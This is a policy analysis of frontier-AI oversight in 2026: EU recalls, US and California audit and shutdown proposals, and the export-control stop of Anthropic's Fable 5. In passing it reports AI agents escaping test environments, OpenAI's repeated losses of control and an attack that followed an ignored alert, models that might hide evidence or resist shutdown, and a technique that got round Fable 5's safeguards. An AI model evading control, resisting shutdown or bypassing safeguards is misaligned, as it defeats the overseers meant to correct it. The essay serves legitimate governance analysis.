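How much harm a later check can prevent depends on how long a model stays in use. Suppose a licensing authority's tests would catch 60% of dangerous models, and a dangerous model is equally likely to cause harm in any week of a two-year life. Licensing would prevent 60% of the harm. If the AI Office used the same tests but needed 12 weeks after release to order a recall, it would prevent 53%, and developers would not have to delay safe models. That trade-off is worthwhile if the harms are survivable. But developers often replace frontier models within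 months. If the model stayed in use for only 26 weeks, the recall would prevent 32%.

Twelve weeks may also be optimistic. On 9 November, 11 weeks after the first requests, the AI Office was still analysing the answers and had not announced an evaluation of any model.

Someone who holds the one-try view would be less interested in averages. In the two-year example, there is still about a one-in-nine chance that a dangerous model causes its catastrophe before the recall, even when the tests identify it correctly. With a licence, a model that failed the tests would never reach the public. (Neither system would help if the catastrophe happened during training.)

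A recall covers only the EU. The developer could keep running the model in the United States, and an agent there could still attack a European company over the internet. The Commission also could not retrieve published weights that people had already downloaded. The threat of a recall is therefore most effective against a commercial model that runs on its developer's own servers, and much less effective against the dangers that make the strongest case for licensing.

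### Stricter checks for a hiring tool than for a frontier model

From December 2027, a company that sells hiring software will need a conformity assessment, a signed declaration, a CE marking and a database entry before selling it. A developer whose model might help someone make a biological weapon needs none of these. A coding agent that can break into other companies isn't on the high-risk list either, unless someone sells it for a listed use. A company that sells a banned app for making fake nude images risks the highest fine, which is up to 7% of turnover according to The Brussels Times. That is more than twice the maximum for a frontier developer that ignores the risk of losing control of its model.

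The Act puts its most formal prior checks on applications, but these are not necessarily strict. The hiring company checks its own work and has to show an authority the result only if asked. By contrast, a frontier developer that has signed the Code must send its full safety report to a specialist regulator. Among applications, only biometric systems and some regulated products must pass an outsider's check before sale.

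The Act's defenders can also point out that the duties for frontier models already apply, while the hiring company has another year to prepare. They have a good reason for treating the two differently. A hiring tool does one job, and a tester can run it on thousands of sample applications and count how often it treats similar people differently. A general-purpose model changes with every update and every new tool a customer connects to it. There is no agreed test for loss of control that a notified body could apply, so a certificate might give the false sense of security that Newsom warned about. Arab48 reports that Virkkunen has defended the Act by saying its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The AI Office can ask for better evidence as testing methods improve, without waiting for the next application.

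Virkkunen went further on 1 December, saying that developers may not continue to develop, release or use a model whose systemic risk is not acceptable, according to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026). If she is right, the Act already prohibits the release of a dangerous model, much as SB 1047 would have done. But her words closely follow the Code of Practice, while Article 55 of the Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks and does not explicitly bar release. The Commission could argue that a developer that releases a model with an unacceptable risk has failed to mitigate it. A company that never signed the Code could dispute that more easily, and a signatory could still argue that the risk was acceptable.

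The AI Office would then have to show that the developer's assessment was wrong. Uuk reports that in November an open letter from The Future Society and other groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to develop the ability to verify claims about computing and test results. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported, before the new powers took effect, that 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety. Until the office can run demanding tests of its own, it would probably have to base any order to recall a model on evidence from the model's developer.

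## Independent audits and government power to stop a model

In 2026, several American lawmakers and AI companies settled on a regulatory design that would rely less on developers' own evidence. Developers would not need permission to train or release a model, but independent auditors would keep checking their work, and an authority could halt a model that became dangerous. By early December, Illinois and California had enacted parts of this design. Neither state had given officials a dedicated power to stop a frontier model, but the federal government had already used export law to stop one in June.

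### Private regulators with a public licence

The idea owes much to the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argued that governments lack the specialist knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. They proposed that government choose the outcomes it wants and require companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators it licenses. These regulators would compete to find better ways of achieving the outcomes, and government would withdraw the licence of any that failed.

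For example, a government might cap the rate at which AI agents escape from test environments. One private regulator might inspect network equipment, while another might require software to monitor the agents. Officials would not need to know in advance which method was better, because they could count the escapes.

Officials cannot count catastrophes in the same way. If a lax regulator lets the yearly chance of a disaster rise from 0.1% to 1%, there is still a 90% chance that no disaster will happen in ten years. Officials would have to judge the regulator by near misses and by repeating some of its tests, which would require some of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

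Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on California's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under the report's approach, the state would set baseline safety standards itself, which gives government a larger role than it would have in a pure regulatory market.

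### Illinois requires audits, while California prepares auditors

Illinois's SB 315 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. According to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor's report must include whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, any material departures from it, the quality of the developer's internal controls, and the auditor's conflicts of interest. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for this work. Illinois's Attorney General and emergency management agency can read the report, and the public gets a summary.

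The audit mainly checks compliance, so a developer could pass by following a weak safety framework. SB 315 also requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but few exist for AI auditing. Four business groups that opposed one of California's audit bills called the existing system of AI auditors "virtually non-existent".

California is trying to create a system of independent AI audits. In September, Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors, and SB 813, which provides for independent verification organisations. Under the July version of SB 813, a commission would write minimum standards for checking compliance with state law and advanced standards for systems that go well beyond it. Verification organisations would be auditors with enough expertise to apply the advanced standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a seven-member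 commission could not understand every industry that uses AI, from healthcare to finance.

The July version did not require developers to hire an auditor, and missing one of the commission's standards would not by itself have made a company liable. California is therefore building a state licensing system for auditors that developers have no general duty to use, while Illinois requires audits but has no such system. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that California must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by 1 December.

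### Who would pay the auditors, and what they would see

The FRONTIER Act would create a federal licence for the organisations that audit developers. A new under secretary of commerce would issue the licences, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft in June and introduced the bill on 23 July.

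The June draft would have made large developers hire a licensed organisation twice a year and give it unredacted documents and access to staff. The organisation would have judged whether the developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer had complied with the law. Federal officials would have received the results and could have referred problems to the Attorney General.

Anthropic's own framework, published that month, called for evaluators to have access to a developer's most capable models and unredacted risk report, then publish their own view of the risks. Evaluators could withhold trade secrets but otherwise criticise the developer freely. The framework also suggested public or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend on any one company.

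By October, Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report, says evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

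California's November report proposes that the state license auditors and be able to revoke their licences. According to CalMatters, the report also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, instead of letting each company choose its own. Auditors would assess models throughout training, development and use, and send their unredacted findings to the state.

### Who could order a stop

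Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

Anthropic's draft would let a federal judge in Washington suspend a model's development, release or internal use at the Commerce Department's request. No other federal body could do so. The government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

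California's report proposes letting officials issue emergency orders against an AI model, which would take effect before a court reviewed them. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order while the case continued. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive effective measure and lift it when the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate the incident.

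The state would use this power only if the developer could not or would not contain the danger itself, as Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

A stop order works only if the developer can carry it out, so the report recommends that developers prove they can shut down their models. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) describes the proposed "kill switch" as several layers of intervention. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, these include halting training, disabling agents and restricting access with the help of cloud companies. Independent testers would check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. But the report concedes that a model already running on independent servers would be hard to stop. This difficulty is also the main limit on a recall in Europe.

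The shutdown requirement revives part of SB 1047, as Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal House bill introduced in July, would also require developers to maintain ways to shut down advanced systems.

| Measure | Who licenses, chooses and pays auditors | Access and reporting | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
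|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No state licence; the developer hires an auditor each year | Auditor sees all materials reasonably necessary; state officials can read the report | No dedicated power | Enacted |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | State registers auditors and approves verification organisations; no general duty to hire one | State still has to set the standards | No dedicated power | Enacted in September; main deadlines in May and December 2027 |
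| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department licenses auditors; under the June draft, developers hire one twice a year | Under the June draft, unredacted documents and access to staff | Commerce Secretary, for an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Before a House committee; Trahan is reported to be redrafting it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department; developers may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours of finishing an assessment | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Anthropic pitched it to lawmakers in October |
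| California's November report | State licenses auditors and might assign them; developers pay fees | Continuous assessment; unredacted findings go to the state; developers report most critical incidents within 48 hours, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 | State officials, with immediate effect and later court review | Recommendations only; four lawmakers have drafted bills |

Some federal proposals take other approaches. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The Stop Rogue AI Act would ask a federal standards agency to write guidelines for controlling AI agents.

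### Newsom's 30 days and the fight over state law

On 23 November, Newsom asked California's legislature to turn the report's recommendations into law within 30 days, before he left office. According to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026), he thought his successor would get it done but would take five or six months longer.

The legislative calendar made his deadline unrealistic. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026), the legislative expert Chris Micheli explained that unfinished bills had lapsed when the old session ended on 30 November. The new legislature would meet for about two hours on 7 December, then break until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office.

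Newsom said on 1 December that he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare for the expected laws, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). The order could save time, but only the legislature can create the proposed shutdown power. Becerra has promised to seek "real shutdown authority". State senator Jerry McNerney has also proposed making safety evaluations compulsory, which would address the main gap in SB 813, the earlier law he wrote.

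In Congress, the dispute is partly about whether states should keep their own laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan's original package would override state laws on how developers build models. The override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

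Trahan has since been working on a version that would override only weaker state laws, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. He had hoped for a committee hearing that month. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

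Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, including California's. The company had said in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". The draft is consistent with that position if it counts as a strong federal law, which is disputed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

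A single national law would spare developers from conflicting audits and orders, but it would leave the public dependent on one administration's willingness to act. In September, Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Under Anthropic's draft, only his Commerce Department could ask a judge, on the government's behalf, to stop a model. Trahan's reported redraft would let states with stricter safeguards keep them, so developers might have to satisfy two authorities.

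### How Washington stopped Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave a small group of cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

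The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic said at the time that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of the problem, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*.

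Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and reported that many less capable ones could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the code. If that is right, stopping Fable 5 denied attackers very little. But Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, and the Commerce Department did not publish its reasons. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible concern that a group linked to China might exploit the weakness, but it relies on anonymous sources for this.

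The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The letter also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

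Under export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But the rule applies only if the company releases the technology itself. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees its answer, not its weights or source code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The government could argue that a foreign company might collect enough of a model's answers to train a similar one. But the rules exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software from this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A company raised some of these objections in a lawsuit on 23 June.

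The suspension ended a week later through negotiation. On 26 June, the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

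Anthropic also added a filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but blocked more harmless requests too. It promised to let officials test future models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release. An order to stop one model therefore helped the government obtain early access to later ones without Congress passing a law.

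The episode showed that officials can take a model off the market almost immediately when it runs on its developer's servers. It also showed that the power to stop a model achieves little if officials don't know where the danger is. On 27 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI let an evaluation continue despite an alert, and that evaluation led to the Hugging Face attack.

### The White House accord

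Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an external auditor and set up a board committee. This resembles the audit half of the design, but the accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. A company that disagreed with its auditor could ignore the advice, and the accord gives officials no power to halt its models.

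The accord may still increase demand for auditors before a law requires them. A company that publicly claims to follow it but doesn't could also face a state consumer-protection suit, as OpenAI now does over its earlier safety assurances.

### Will auditors criticise the companies that pay them?

An auditor that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors face "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Reviews done by invitation can also be limited in scope. The terms of METR's review of the Hugging Face attack, for example, excluded OpenAI's response.

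Anthropic's draft would ban fees that depend on an audit's result, but auditors would still have a financial incentive to please their clients. An auditor with four clients that each pay $10 million a year would lose a quarter of its revenue if one left over an unfavorable result.

Assigning auditors should help. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a similar reform in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. Others received randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and whose readings a second team sometimes checked. Auditors chosen by the factories tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, even when it was higher. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then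 polluted less.

The experiment changed several rules at once, so assigning the auditors may not explain all of the improvement. No instrument measures loss of control in AI the way a meter measures pollution, which makes it harder for a second team to show that the first was wrong. But California could reproduce much of the reform by assigning auditors, paying them from a common fund and repeating some of their tests, which would be much stronger than relying on a ban on certain fees.

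### The cost of a false alarm

Continuous checking creates many opportunities for error. Suppose auditors check ten models every week, and each check has a 1% chance of falsely indicating imminent danger. The auditors would raise about five false alarms a year. If a real danger appears once every five years and auditors catch it 80% of the time, only about 3% of all alarms would be real.

Suppose each alarm leads to an 18-day stop, like the one in June, and each day costs society $20 million. The system would be worthwhile only if each disaster it prevented would have caused more than about $12 billion of damage. If officials could tell real alarms from false ones during a two-day stop, that threshold would fall to about $1.3 billion, not counting the cost of keeping a dangerous model offline for longer.

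A short first order that expires unless officials produce better evidence is therefore better than an open-ended one, and officials would need less certainty to issue it. California's requirement to use the least restrictive measure would also help, because officials could cut an agent's internet access or pause one test without withdrawing a product from millions of customers.

### Stop powers in political hands

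The June order made some observers suspect that the administration was targeting Anthropic, which had already clashed with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the order's breadth unprecedented and noted that nobody had explained why it covered only Anthropic. This does not prove a political motive, but the secrecy made the suspicion hard to dispel.

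A state could also misuse the power to stop a model. Newsom is a likely presidential candidate, and shutting down an unpopular company's model would attract national attention. Requiring officials to publish their reasons, apply the same threshold to every company and quickly defend any shutdown order in court would make abuse harder.

Anthropic's draft protects developers more because a judge must approve a stop before it takes effect, but this causes delay. California's approach is faster, but a company may lose business before a judge finds that the order was unjustified. A reasonable compromise would let officials stop a model for a day or two and require a judge's approval to extend the stop.

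Court review is much less useful against an official who refuses to stop a politically favoured company. Sending auditors' unredacted findings to more than one authority would make such a refusal harder to hide. This is another reason to let the states keep some power, even if Congress gives the main role to a federal agency.

### Can anyone prove an "imminent risk" in time?

In Anthropic's draft, the 72-hour reporting period starts only when the evaluator finishes its assessment. An evaluator that finished on 11 July, the day the Hugging Face attack began, could have waited until 14 July to report, when the attack was already over. Commerce officials would still have had to prepare a case for the judge.

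The earlier warning on 27 June came in time, but suspicious network activity would not have shown an imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A government using that standard probably could not have stopped the evaluation. California's alternative ground, a serious risk of losing human control, fits the warning much better. With a 48-hour reporting deadline, officials could have known by 29 June, but only if someone had recognised the alert as reportable. An independent auditor with access to the same alerts might have recognised it even if OpenAI's staff did not.

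A lower standard would lead to more stops. If officials halted all testing for two days after each of OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control, the halts would total over 160 days if none overlapped. Officials would therefore need to respond to most of these incidents with narrower measures.

People who hold the one-try view object to waiting until danger is imminent, because the model may hide the evidence or become able to resist shutdown before anyone looks for it. California's report proposes one power that could apply earlier, a cap on the use of AI to design more powerful AI. It also proposes requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Officials could track that figure before a dangerous model existed, though it is a poor guide to whether the resulting model will be safe.
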